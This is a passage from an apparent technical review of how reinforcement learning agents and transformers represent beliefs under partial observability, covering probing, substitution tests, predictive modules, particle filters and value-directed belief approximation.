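The state dissimilarity $D_s$ is the distance between the translated state and the state that the target agent really reached. It is a decoding test, like a probe. The output dissimilarity $D_o$ is a substitution test. The researchers take out the target agent's own state, put the translated one in its place, and measure how far the resulting output is from the source agent's. (For predictions, the difference $d$ is a divergence between probability distributions. For bandits, it is a difference in expected reward, since several policies may be equally good.)

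When the target is the trained network, $D_o$ is direct evidence of whether the network works with a belief. If a memory state built only from the Bayes-optimal agent's counts leads to the same outputs as the original one, then the network's outputs depend only on those counts. A decoding test cannot establish this, because a memory state can hold information that doesn't affect what the network does.

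Mikulik and colleagues ran the comparison on 14 tasks of 20 steps each, training ten networks per task. In ten of the tasks, the networks learned to predict the next observation, such as a coin flip or a draw from a bell curve. They learned from reward only in the other four, all two-armed bandits. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents, making nearly the same predictions and, in the bandits, earning nearly the same rewards.

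The translation from network to Bayes-optimal agent also worked well, with low $D_s$ on nearly all tasks and low $D_o$. A network's memory state therefore contains the information a Bayes-optimal agent needs. In the opposite direction, $D_o$ was often substantial, because a network run from a translated Bayes-optimal state frequently gave outputs that differed from the Bayes-optimal ones. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks keep more information than they need, as the recorder does when it keeps the order of the flips.

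In the coin example, this can make the outputs wrong even when the states look close. A translator that minimises squared error will map "one head, one tail" to a pattern halfway between the network's patterns for the two orders. If those patterns are near each other, $D_s$ is small. But the network may never have been in the halfway pattern during training, in which case it was not trained on what to output there.

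The method may also explain the failure. A memory state in these experiments has 64 numbers, or 512 for the bandits, while the Bayes-optimal state has two to four. The translator supplied only as many numbers as the Bayes-optimal state has, along the directions in which the memory state varied most, and the researchers set everything else to its average. After training, these directions covered 88% to 97% of the variation. If the remainder affected the outputs, the substitution could fail even in a network whose memory state depended only on the counts.

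The reservoir effect appeared here too, as $D_s$ in the bandits was often no better after training than before. $D_o$ is less prone to this effect, because an untrained network's outputs are arbitrary and will not match a Bayes-optimal agent's, however much of the history its memory state preserves. Kuo and colleagues used the same two-way test in 2025 to compare black-box agents with agents that have a predictive module.

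### The geometry of beliefs in transformers

Researchers can also use a probe to test a detailed prediction about what an agent's full set of beliefs should look like. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer carries no memory state forward, since it has access to the whole sequence so far at every step. Its layers add their results to a running set of activations called the residual stream. The transformers in this study were trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence, without any reward.

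The sequences came from a process with three hidden states that produces the letters A, B and C. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter moves the point according to Bayes' rule. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could therefore draw this fractal before they looked at any network. They then used linear regression to map the 64 activations in the last layer to the three probabilities, and the resulting points formed the same fractal.

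To check that the regression, which had 64 inputs, was not producing the fractal by overfitting, Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%, where the fractal was still clear. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence was paired with another sequence's belief, the regression put all the points in the middle of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually over training, which counts against the reservoir effect as the explanation.

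A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. A predictor should give even odds on the next bit whether it is waiting for the first random bit or the second, though what it should expect later differs. The transformer represented these two beliefs differently, even though predicting the next bit does not require it. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95), and followed differences between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). No single layer contained the beliefs, so finding them required combining the activations of all layers.

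This result does not automatically extend to agents trained on reward. Training on reward favors preserving only the differences between beliefs that affect reward, as Hennig and colleagues' two-unit networks illustrate, whereas training to predict every future symbol favors preserving any difference that affects later symbols. The processes also had only three to five hidden states. For real language, a full belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could hold it only in compressed form.

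A good predictor does not have to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the random-bit process perfectly without doing so. They add that they did not test whether their own networks carry out anything like Bayes' rule. They found the beliefs but did not replace them to see what would change.

### Does a belief that a probe finds affect behaviour?

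Later work on language models has made such replacements. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden, but after each round the assistant learns which flight the user wanted. They compared two versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. One had learned to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistakes it made when it had little evidence. The other had learned from the user's true choices. Both were trained by supervision rather than reward, but the comparison is still useful because only the training signal differs.

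The model trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases, and the other trained model in 69%. Linear probes decoded beliefs about the user from both models, but almost nothing from the original model. Before the last round of evidence, the gap between decoded and correct beliefs was 0.25 for the first model and 0.40 for the second, on a standard measure where zero is perfect. From the probes alone, one would conclude that both trained models had beliefs and that the first model's were somewhat more accurate.

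When the researchers intervened by writing a particular belief about the user into the first model's activations, its recommendations shifted only partly in the expected direction, and no single layer or position accounted for the whole effect. The second model was less consistent, and its decoded beliefs contained more information than its recommendations reflected. Transferring beliefs from the first model to the second improved the second's recommendations, but they remained worse than the first's, so the models differed both in what they believed and in how far they acted on it. Across both models, recommendations were no closer to the ideal in cases where the decoded belief was more accurate. Evidently, a probe can find a belief that has little to do with what a model does.

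### What capable agents must know

These experiments all studied particular networks, but some recent theorems apply to any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, whatever its design or training. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices, without looking inside it.

Suppose we want to know the probability $P$ that pressing a button in one room takes the agent to another. With its first action, the agent must commit to reaching the other room either "at most $k$" or "more than $k$" times. It then has to press the button in the first room 100 times, and it succeeds if the result matches its commitment. A capable agent commits to whichever result is more likely. We repeat the test for different values of $k$ and note where the agent's choice switches. If it switches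 at around $k = 30$, then $P$ is around 0.3.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the state completely and does not choose at random. For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals in a row, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

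$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals and at most 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. Richens and colleagues proved that no such guarantee holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

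A world model in this sense corresponds to the transition probabilities $T$ in the belief update, whereas a belief concerns which state the environment is in now. Richens and colleagues assume that the state is always visible, so the agent never has to infer it. They also stress that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. They left open what an agent would have to know about states it cannot see.

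*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and to agents that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. However, its proof counts against the argument for beliefs. In the example with the button, an agent that cannot see which room it is in can wander and press things at random. With no time limit, it will eventually have pressed the button in the right room 100 times. Its only real decision is its first, between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$", and for that it needs to know $P$ but not where it is.

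Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The theorem holds even if all states look the same, and the agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent cannot see. If they referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy.

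Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to beliefs by testing agents on their predictions of observations. Each test names a sequence of actions and an event, and the agent bets on whether the event would follow. Good performance does not generally reveal the transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations, but it does constrain the agent's memory. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, and both histories are equally common. An agent that can tell them apart can win 80% of its bets. An agent whose memory is the same after both has to bet the same way on each, so it wins 50% on average, which is 37.5% below the best possible score. Any agent that does better must distinguish the two histories in its memory to some extent.

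An agent that does well on such bets must therefore preserve the differences that a belief would preserve, at least those that the tests cover. It can keep other differences too, so the recorder meets the requirement trivially by keeping all histories apart. Nayebi shows that if one also assumes that memories are minimal, any two near-perfect agents must draw the same distinctions. Even then, they may encode those distinctions differently, and the code can be as unreadable as the random numbers for the bandit's win and loss counts.

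## How can training produce beliefs that people can read?

An agent can earn the same reward whatever code it uses to represent what it knows, so training on reward alone does not favour codes that people can read. *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (2019) argued that reward is generally too weak a signal to produce a rich belief at all. Researchers who want readable beliefs therefore also train the network to predict what it will observe next, show it the correct answer during training, or build the belief update into the agent. Some of these methods produce probabilities that a person can read directly, while others produce a code that needs a further mapping, such as another trained network, to translate it.

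### A code trained to predict

Kuo and colleagues gave their agents a predictive module. At each step the encoder, a recurrent network with 256 units, takes in the latest observation and reward and the previous action. It outputs a code, which consists of the means and variances of a few numbers called latent variables. The Tiger problem uses two latent variables, so the code has four numbers. Two small networks, the decoders, take a sample of the latent variables along with the agent's next action and predict the next observation and reward. The policy is a separate small network that takes only the code as input.

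To predict well in the Tiger problem, the module has to work out the belief. Suppose the agent hears correctly 80% of the time and believes with probability 0.94 that the tiger is on the left. If it listens again, it should expect a sound from the left with probability 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06, or 0.76. If its belief were 0.80, that probability would be 0.68. Each belief implies a different prediction, so the code has to distinguish them, but it can leave out the order of the sounds, which doesn't affect the prediction.

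Write $q_t$ for the distribution that the encoder outputs at step $t$, and $m_t$ for latent variables drawn from it. Training maximises

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_{m_t \sim q_t}\big[\log p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}) \Big)$$

The first two terms are high when the decoders assigned high probability to what then happened. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the previous one, and its weight $\lambda$ is 0.01. At the first step, a standard bell curve replaces the previous distribution.

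Most networks of this type (variational autoencoders) use a fixed prior as the distribution on the right of the KL term. Kuo and colleagues use the previous posterior instead because, in Bayesian filtering, the belief after one observation is the starting point for the next. The distribution that maximises the expected log-probability of an observation minus the divergence from a prior is also exactly the posterior given by Bayes' rule. As in Bayes' rule, a confident belief is harder to move. Shifting the mean of a latent variable by 1, with its variance unchanged, adds 0.5 to the divergence if that variance is 1, but 50 if it is 0.01.

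Still, this only imitates Bayesian filtering. The objective scores the code on the next observation rather than the one the encoder has just received. The small weight on the KL term makes the pull towards the old belief much weaker than in Bayes' rule. The prior also leaves out the prediction step. If the tiger may have moved since the last sound, the correct belief should move back towards 0.5, but the KL term penalises that change.

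Reward gradients do not reach the encoder, so reward trains the policy to use the code but cannot change what the code contains. Zintgraf and colleagues had also used this arrangement. The policy therefore has to rely on information that helps to predict the next step, which could leave out something important. In the random-bit process that Shai and colleagues studied, two different beliefs give the same odds for the next bit, so a module that looks one step ahead can predict equally well without distinguishing them. Kuo and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead as future work, and there is older evidence that this can matter. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and Piot (2018) trained networks by prediction and then used separate predictors to recover facts such as the agent's position in a 3D maze. The networks encoded both the position and how uncertain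 it was, but with one of the training methods, accurate beliefs in visually complex environments depended on predicting several steps ahead.

### How close the codes came to the correct beliefs

Guo and colleagues had no exact beliefs to compare with, but Kuo and colleagues chose tasks small enough to compute them. Kuo and colleagues also trained RL² agents for comparison. These agents had the same layers as the predictive agents, including an equally narrow layer in place of the code, but no decoders. Any difference between the two kinds of agent should therefore come from their training, not the narrow layer.

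There were nine tasks, not counting one designed to require exploration. One was the two-armed bandit with 40 pulls. Three were changing bandits, in which each lever switched at random between a higher and a lower payout probability. Four were versions of the Tiger problem, in which the tiger either stayed on one side or changed sides, and hearing was either 80% or 70% accurate. In the last task, a cart moved along a track towards a hidden goal at +1 or −1, and the reward was a noisy measure of its distance from the goal.

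Both kinds of agent came close to the Bayes-optimal return in eight of the nine tasks. In the hardest version of Tiger, with a changing tiger and 70% accuracy, only the predictive agents did.

The researchers then applied state machine simulation to the codes, training networks to translate in both directions between each code and the correct belief. The table gives the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100:

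| Task | Code to belief, RL² | Code to belief, predictive | Belief to code, RL² | Belief to code, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, identical levers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Changing bandit, unequal payouts | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Changing Tiger, 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
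| Goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive agents had lower errors throughout when translating from belief to code, which tests compactness. In the hardest version of Tiger, the error was 2.3 for them and 7.1 for RL². The results for translating from code to belief depended on the task. The predictive agents did better in the ordinary bandit and the goal cart, but in the changing bandits and Tiger, the RL² code was about as easy to translate, or easier. With a fixed tiger and 80% accuracy, the translated belief was typically off by about 3 percentage points for RL² and 6 for the predictive agents. In those tasks, anyone with the translator could have read the black-box agent's belief at least as accurately as the predictive agents'. Prediction made the code there more compact but did not make it contain more of the belief. This is also evidence against the 2019 argument that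 reward is too weak a signal, at least in tasks this small.

The advantage in compactness should also be interpreted with caution. Squared errors depend on scale, so a code that uses smaller numbers gets smaller errors, and a code that never changed could be predicted perfectly from the belief. The substitution test avoids this problem because it compares returns. When a code translated from the correct belief replaced the agent's own, the difference in return was similar for both kinds of agent in the changing bandits and in changing Tiger with 80% accuracy. In Tiger with a fixed tiger and 70% accuracy, the difference was about a third as large for the predictive agents. This suggests that any other information about the history in the RL² code often made little difference to the agent's return.

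The compactness is also limited to the code. The agent carries its memory between steps in the encoder's 256 units, and the encoder computes the code from them at each step. Kuo and colleagues found that this memory state was far from compact in both kinds of agent. In the ordinary bandit and in Tiger with a fixed tiger, the error in mapping beliefs to memory states was higher for the predictive agents than for RL². Reading the code therefore shows which belief the policy received, but not how the agent arrived at it.

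### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which parts of the training were responsible, Kuo and colleagues trained one set of agents without the KL term. In the ordinary bandit, the error in predicting the belief from the code rose from 1.8 to 4.2. In the hardest version of Tiger, the substitution test's error rose from about 2 to about 30, with large differences between runs. But in the changing bandit with identical levers, the error in predicting the code from the belief fell from 1.09 to 0.45. The KL term may do some harm in that task because it penalises the drift that a changing task requires, although removing it brought no such benefit in changing Tiger. In the goal cart, the error in predicting the code from the belief fell from 13.2 to 3.2, while the error in predicting the belief from the code rose from 0.24 to 1.75. Both can happen together because a code that contains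 less of the belief can be easier to predict from it.

In another set of agents, both reward gradients and predictions trained the encoder. Adding reward gradients slightly improved all four measures in the ordinary bandit. In the changing bandit with identical levers, it raised the belief-to-code error from 1.09 to 1.43, and in changing Tiger it had no clear benefit. Kuo and colleagues conclude that reward gradients are not necessary for a good code. Their results support this, but do not show that the gradients do harm.

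The predictive module makes training 30 to 40% longer because it adds two networks to train. After training, the agents are about as fast as RL².

### What it takes to read the code

Nobody could tell from the four numbers in the Tiger code how probable the agent thinks it is that the tiger is on the left, although Kuo and colleagues call their agents' representations interpretable. Training assigns no meaning to either latent variable. The translator that recovers the belief is a network with three hidden layers, trained on several hundred games labelled with the correct belief. Those labels would not be available for a task where nobody can compute the correct belief.

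The decoders may provide a way around this, because they already turn the code into predictions about things that people can name. Suppose the observation decoder gives a probability $p$ of hearing the tiger on the left if the agent listens now. With 80% accuracy and a fixed tiger, the belief that the tiger is on the left must be $(p - 0.2)/0.6$, so a prediction of 0.76 means a belief of about 0.93. This fixed rule needs no labelled games, but it does need an accurate decoder and a person who knows how the hidden fact affects the observations. That is easy for one tiger and two doors but much harder for a robot with a camera.

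### Training on the correct belief

If a simulator can compute the correct belief, a designer can simply train the agent to output it. Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, added an output to a recurrent agent that gives a probability $\hat b(s)$ for each hidden state. They added the following penalty to the usual training loss:

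$$H(b, \hat b) = -\sum_s b(s) \log \hat b(s)$$

The penalty is smallest when the output equals the correct belief $b$, which the simulator supplies. After training, the agent needs only its history.

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, a robot finger moves along a line above two bumps and has to push the right-hand one without disturbing the other. The finger can sense the bumps only by touch, so its first contact may not reveal which bump it has found. The researchers plotted the agent's output beside the correct belief about where the bumps were, and the two had nearly the same shape. A person can read this output without translation because the designers decided in advance what each probability refers to.

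However, the policy draws on the same layer of features as the belief output, not on these probabilities, so it may use features that the belief output ignores. The readable belief might then be accurate without being the reason for what the robot does.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving the correct belief to the policy directly. In four standard problems, this worked about as well as the added output. In Hallway-2, a maze with very noisy movement and sensors, both earned about 0.35, while a recurrent agent with neither earned 0.10. But in three robot tasks, only the agent with the added output reached a perfect success rate, and it kept that rate on a physical robot without further training. The agent that received the correct belief did significantly worse.

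Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse rewards. The robot gets no reward until it succeeds, so an agent that learns only from reward can't learn anything before then, while the added output gives the network something to learn at every step. But adding the output to the agent that received the correct belief closed only about half the gap. They suspect that a network has trouble learning from a long list of probabilities, which in these tasks covers as many as 256 hidden states. If so, the form of belief that people can read most easily is not always the best one to give to a policy.

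### A learned belief with a guarantee

*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) requires the true hidden state during training, for example from a simulator or extra sensors, but not the correct belief. The method first trains a simplified model of the environment with its own latent states, then trains a network to imitate the Bayesian belief update in that model. The network keeps a vector called the sub-belief, and a second network, a normalising flow, turns this vector into a probability distribution over latent states. The policy takes only the sub-belief as input, and reward gradients do not change how the agent computes it.

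The appeal of this method is its guarantee. If $V$ is the expected return of the policy in the real environment and $\bar V$ its expected return in the model, then on average over histories

$$|V - \bar V| \;\le\; \frac{L_R + L_R^{\varphi} + \bar R\, L_\tau + \gamma\,\frac{\bar R}{1-\gamma}\,\big(L_P + L_P^{\varphi} + L_\tau + L_O\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $L_R$, $L_P$ and $L_O$ are the model's errors about rewards, transitions and observations, $L_\tau$ is the error of the learned belief update, and $\bar R$ is the largest reward in the model. The two terms marked $\varphi$ compare the rewards and transitions that follow from the actual latent state with those that follow from states drawn from the belief.

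In practice the guarantee is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, yet a transition error of 0.01 adds 99 to the bound. The terms marked $\varphi$ also stay above zero, even for a perfect belief, if the agent is unsure about something that affects rewards or transitions. A second theorem bounds the difference in value between histories with similar latent beliefs, but its error term grows as the histories become rarer. The distance in these theorems is hard to minimise, so Avalos and colleagues train on a KL divergence instead, which gives guarantees only as it approaches zero.

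In 2023, Avalos and colleagues compared the method with a recurrent agent and a particle-based one. Only this method could recall the suit of a card from eight steps earlier. On a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, it learned more slowly than the recurrent agent but eventually performed as well.

A person needs two mappings to read this agent's belief. The first is the flow, which gives a distribution over latent states, but those states have no names. The second is the model's decoder, which maps latent states to true states. A person could therefore draw a thousand latent states from the belief, decode them and count how many have the card in question as a heart. Avalos and colleagues show a two-dimensional map of the beliefs, in which neighbouring points have similar values. This is evidence that the beliefs are useful for choosing actions, but it does not show what any of them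 is about.

### Beliefs made of particles

A particle filter represents a belief as a collection of guesses about the hidden state, called particles, so a person can read the belief by counting the particles in each state. In Kaelbling and colleagues' example with four squares, the filter could start with 300 particles, 100 on each of the three squares that look the same. When the agent moves east, each particle moves at random according to the transition probabilities, which leaves about 20, 90, 100 and 90 particles on the four squares. The agent does not see the goal, which is on the third square, so the filter gives the 100 particles there a weight of zero. It then draws 300 new particles from the rest, about 30, 135, 0 and 135, which matches the exact belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

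Counting particles works because each one stands for a square that somebody has named. Gupta and colleagues also use particles with a known meaning, in real coordinates such as the position of a moving target, so the total weight of the particles in a region is the probability that the target is there. A policy network cannot use an unordered set of particles directly, so an encoder turns them into a code that the network takes as input. The policy's input is again different from the readable belief, but here the policy's only information about the hidden state comes from the particles.

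*Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) built a particle filter into an agent that learns without access to the true state. Each particle is a learned vector with a weight, and a second recurrent network summarises the set for the policy. The agent did better than recurrent agents on the Mountain Hike and on Atari games in which half the frames were blank. The spread of the particles reflects uncertainty, but a person cannot tell what the agent is uncertain about because the vectors are unlabelled. Training used both prediction and reward to make the model useful for control. A later ablation by Kuo and colleagues suggests that small tasks do not need the reward part.

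In *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, Tan and Xu (2026) let the agent learn the model of the environment while it keeps an explicit particle filter. They prove a bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with the optimal policy. The bound adds up the losses from errors in the learned model, too few particles, too few simulated futures and looking too few steps ahead. On a version of the Tiger problem that meets their assumptions, the error from the particles fell from 0.144 with 8 particles to 0.012 with 512. An engineer can learn more about what to improve from this bound than from the guarantee of *The Wasserstein Believer*, but the bound holds only if every action leaves some chance of reaching the same set of states and no observation ever rules out a state completely.

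Using a perfect sensor to search for an object breaks the second condition. If the object is equally likely to be in any of 100 places and the agent has 100 particles, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that no particle starts in the right place. Reweighting the particles cannot fix this. A person reading the belief would see a probability of zero for the object's true location and could not tell whether that came from evidence or from having too few particles.

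Tan and Xu's clearest example of a readable belief is for a system whose position is visible but whose velocity is hidden. They plot the mean of the particles and a range that contains 80% of them, alongside the true velocity. The plot clearly shows the particles following the velocity while the system is stable and losing it when the system becomes unstable. The method had mixed results at earning reward. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, it was mostly competitive with recurrent agents early in training, but it struggled to control a running robot (HalfCheetah) whose position was hidden. For these experiments, Tan and Xu also replaced the search over future beliefs that their theory analyses with a simpler planner, which chooses actions as though the hidden state were about to become known and so assigns no value to information.

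### Splitting memory into an estimate and an uncertainty

The code can be much simpler than a cloud of particles. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) proposes splitting a recurrent network's memory into an estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\Sigma$, and giving the policy both. (RWKV is a recurrent design that can train in parallel, like a transformer.) The pilot experiment uses a small stand-in for the full network. The agent has to guess whether a hidden label is +1 or −1, and each observation is the label plus noise. The amount of noise is also hidden and varies from episode to episode. The agent gains 1 for a right guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.05 each time it waits for another observation.

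The agent cannot decide when to stop from the average observation alone. If four observations average 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the label is +1 with probability 0.98. If the standard deviation is 1.8, the same average gives a probability of only 0.77.

Even so, the explicit uncertainty hardly affected the returns. The agent with both parts earned 0.919 on average, and one with an ordinary recurrent summary earned 0.924. When Xiao tested them with more noise than in training, the agent with both parts earned slightly more, 0.650 against 0.643. Each agent had three runs, with spreads of more than 0.01, so neither gap means much. Xiao also trained a version on the correct belief about the label, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done. Under the heavier noise it earned 0.634, less than the version without this training, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well.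 Xiao attributes this to the agent specialising too closely in the training conditions.

In the pilot, a person who knows the running average, the spread and the number of observations can calculate an approximate probability with a short formula. The full design would lose this advantage because the network would learn to produce $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from its memory. If it were trained only on reward, nothing would ensure that the output labeled uncertainty measured uncertainty.

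### Who names the hidden facts?

The methods differ in what they require and in what a person can read from the result:

| Method | What training requires | What a person can read | Does the policy act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive module (Kuo and colleagues) | Observations and rewards | A learned code, through a translator or the decoders | Yes |
| Added belief output (Nguyen and colleagues) | The correct belief, from a simulator | Probabilities of named states | Not directly |
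| *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos and colleagues) | The true state | A learned vector, through a flow and a decoder | Yes |
| Particles in real coordinates (Gupta and colleagues) | A model with named states | Probabilities, by counting | Through an encoder |
| Learned particles (Igl and colleagues) | Observations and rewards | Nothing without a further mapping | Through a second network |
| Estimate and uncertainty (Xiao) | Observations and rewards | A mean and a spread, through a formula | Yes |

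A person can read probabilities directly only if somebody named the hidden states before training. When a method learns from observations and rewards alone, anyone who wants to read the learned code has to connect it to recognisable facts after training. This is hardest in the environments where learned codes are most attractive, because nobody can list the hidden states there.

A designer can also use a readable belief only during training and deploy an agent without one. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that must make sure a person has everything they need, such as keys and an umbrella, before they leave the house. In a simulator, a planner tracks an explicit belief with a particle filter and acts only when it is sure enough. A network then learns to imitate the planner from raw observations.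 In the search tasks used to test the method, the network succeeded more than 90% of the time, while ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded at most 5% of the time. The network learned to hold back an irreversible action until it had the information it needed. Engineers don't have to estimate beliefs on the deployed robot, but if it lets someone leave without their keys, they have no explicit belief to inspect and must probe the network's memory state instead.

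## How much of a belief does an agent need to keep?

Most of the methods described so far train an agent to represent the whole belief, or whatever helps predict the next observation. But a belief covers every hidden fact in the model, including those that never affect which action is best. A robot looking for keys may be unsure how many books are on the shelf, but knowing the number would not change where it looks. If the robot's network uses part of its memory for the books, it has less left for the keys.

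### Which errors are costly

The basic argument comes from *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2013), which dates from 2000. Poupart and Boutilier proposed judging an approximate belief by how much reward the agent loses by using it, rather than by its distance from the correct belief.

Their example is a machine that stamps two parts. Suppose the machine is faulty with probability 0.2. A faulty machine makes each part defective with probability 0.9, and a sound one makes no defects. Each part is then defective with probability 0.18, and both are with probability 0.16. An agent that stores only the two separate probabilities, and treats the parts as independent, puts the chance of two defects at 0.03. If the factory ships or scraps each part without testing it, this error doesn't affect its decisions, because each depends only on the 0.18. If the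 two parts back each other up in one device, the error matters, because the device's reliability depends on the chance that both parts are defective.

A small error in an agent's belief can substantially lower its expected reward. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem, with a single opening and 80% listening accuracy, misjudges its belief for one decision. If it uses 0.80 when the correct belief is 0.50, it loses nothing, because it should listen in both cases. If it uses 0.98 when the correct belief is 0.94, it opens a door for an expected reward of 3.5, when listening would have given an expected 6.4.

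Poupart and Boutilier give a method for bounding how much an agent can lose by approximating its belief. The expected return of any fixed plan is a linear function of the belief, so an approximation does harm only when it makes the wrong plan look best. For each plan, their algorithm finds the other plans that the approximation could make the agent switch to, then bounds the loss from switching. The drawback is that the algorithm needs a solution to the POMDP first.

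In *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression* (2011, first published in 2005), Roy, Gordon and Thrun compressed a robot's belief about its position in a nursing home into a few numbers, chosen so that the original belief could be rebuilt from them. They granted that the ideal would be the most compact code that minimises control errors, but their approach was easier. They also showed that a robot can keep too little of its belief. A planner that used only a single best guess of the robot's position drifted off course in the open parts of the building and declared that it had arrived when it had not. A planner that took account of its uncertainty followed the walls, where the robot's short-range sensors were useful, and arrived reliably.

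### What a network forgets by itself

An agent trained on reward alone might learn to discard irrelevant facts. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this in 2022 by adding one or four extra variables to the T-Maze and the Mountain Hike. Each variable drifts at random and affects nothing else, including the reward, but the agent receives a noisy reading of it at every step. A full belief would still have to track it. With their drift and noise levels, the correct estimate soon settles into a fixed rule, moving about 62% of the way towards each new reading.

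In networks with GRU cells, the memory state gained information about the relevant variables during training and lost information about the drifting ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy in the maze and its return had stopped improving.

The forgetting was incomplete, though. With four drifting variables in the maze, the memory state still held more information about them than about the maze, because four continuous quantities contain much more information than the maze does. One type of memory cell, the BRC, did not lose information even about a single drifting variable. With four, neither the BRC nor the LSTM came near the best return. In the Mountain Hike, agents with more irrelevant variables took longer to reach their best policy.

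Training on prediction has the opposite effect. The predictive module of Kuo and colleagues would have to track the drifting variables, because this improves its predictions of the next readings. *TaskSense* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that learn a model of their environment from images. Its filter removes irrelevant parts of the image before they reach the encoder, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them. The filter learns what to keep partly through a second training task that directs attention to the parts of the image that matter for control.

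### Modelling only what affects reward

In *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to remove irrelevant facts before learning the belief. Their main example is a game called Sphinx. One of three boxes contains a reward of 1, and opening any box ends the game. The agent can consult a sphinx, which reduces its total reward by 0.2 and shows it the right box for a single step. An agent that asks, remembers and opens the right box earns 0.8, while one that guesses earns 0.33 on average.

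The full state is a grid of 192 numbers, and the agent can see all of it except which box is correct. A model that got only the box wrong would still reproduce 190 of the 192 numbers. When a network is trained to reproduce the state, picking the wrong box therefore adds little to its error.

Their method, Believer, has access to the true state during training and uses one encoder for that state and another for the agent's observation. The two codes are trained to predict, together, the next reward and the next pair of codes. A penalty on the information in the state code discourages overlap with the observation code. The state code should then keep only the facts that affect reward and that the agent cannot see, such as which box is the right one in Sphinx. Another network learns the distribution of this code given the history, and the policy receives samples from that distribution along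 with the current observation.

When Wang and colleagues' network modelled a belief over the whole grid instead, the agent failed at Sphinx and learned much more slowly in a second game, Cookie, where it searches corridors for food. Leaving the visible facts in the state code also ruined performance in Sphinx, but not in Cookie, which has many more hidden facts to track. The full method still worked when the border of the Sphinx grid flashed in random colours.

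The narrower belief was also fairly easy to read. When the researchers limited the state code to two numbers and plotted samples from the belief, the samples formed a separate cluster for each box the sphinx could have named. If the agent had not asked the sphinx, the samples were spread over all three clusters. But the plot shows nothing about hidden facts that the reward ignores.

### Ten inputs for one policy

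Believer differs from its competitors in several ways, so its success doesn't show how much the form of the belief matters. In November 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested this factor separately by changing only the encoder between the particles and the policy, while keeping the particle filter, learning algorithm and policy network the same. They compared nine encoders, plus a baseline in which the policy received recent raw observations instead of a belief.

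The simplest encoder gives the policy the mean and covariance of the particles, which for positions on a plane takes five numbers. Another gives the mean and the higher moments of each coordinate, up to the eighth. (The third moment, for example, measures how lopsided a distribution is.)

Four of the encoders use the cumulant-generating function. For particles $x_i$ with weights $w_i$, it is

$$K(t) = \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{t \cdot x_i}$$

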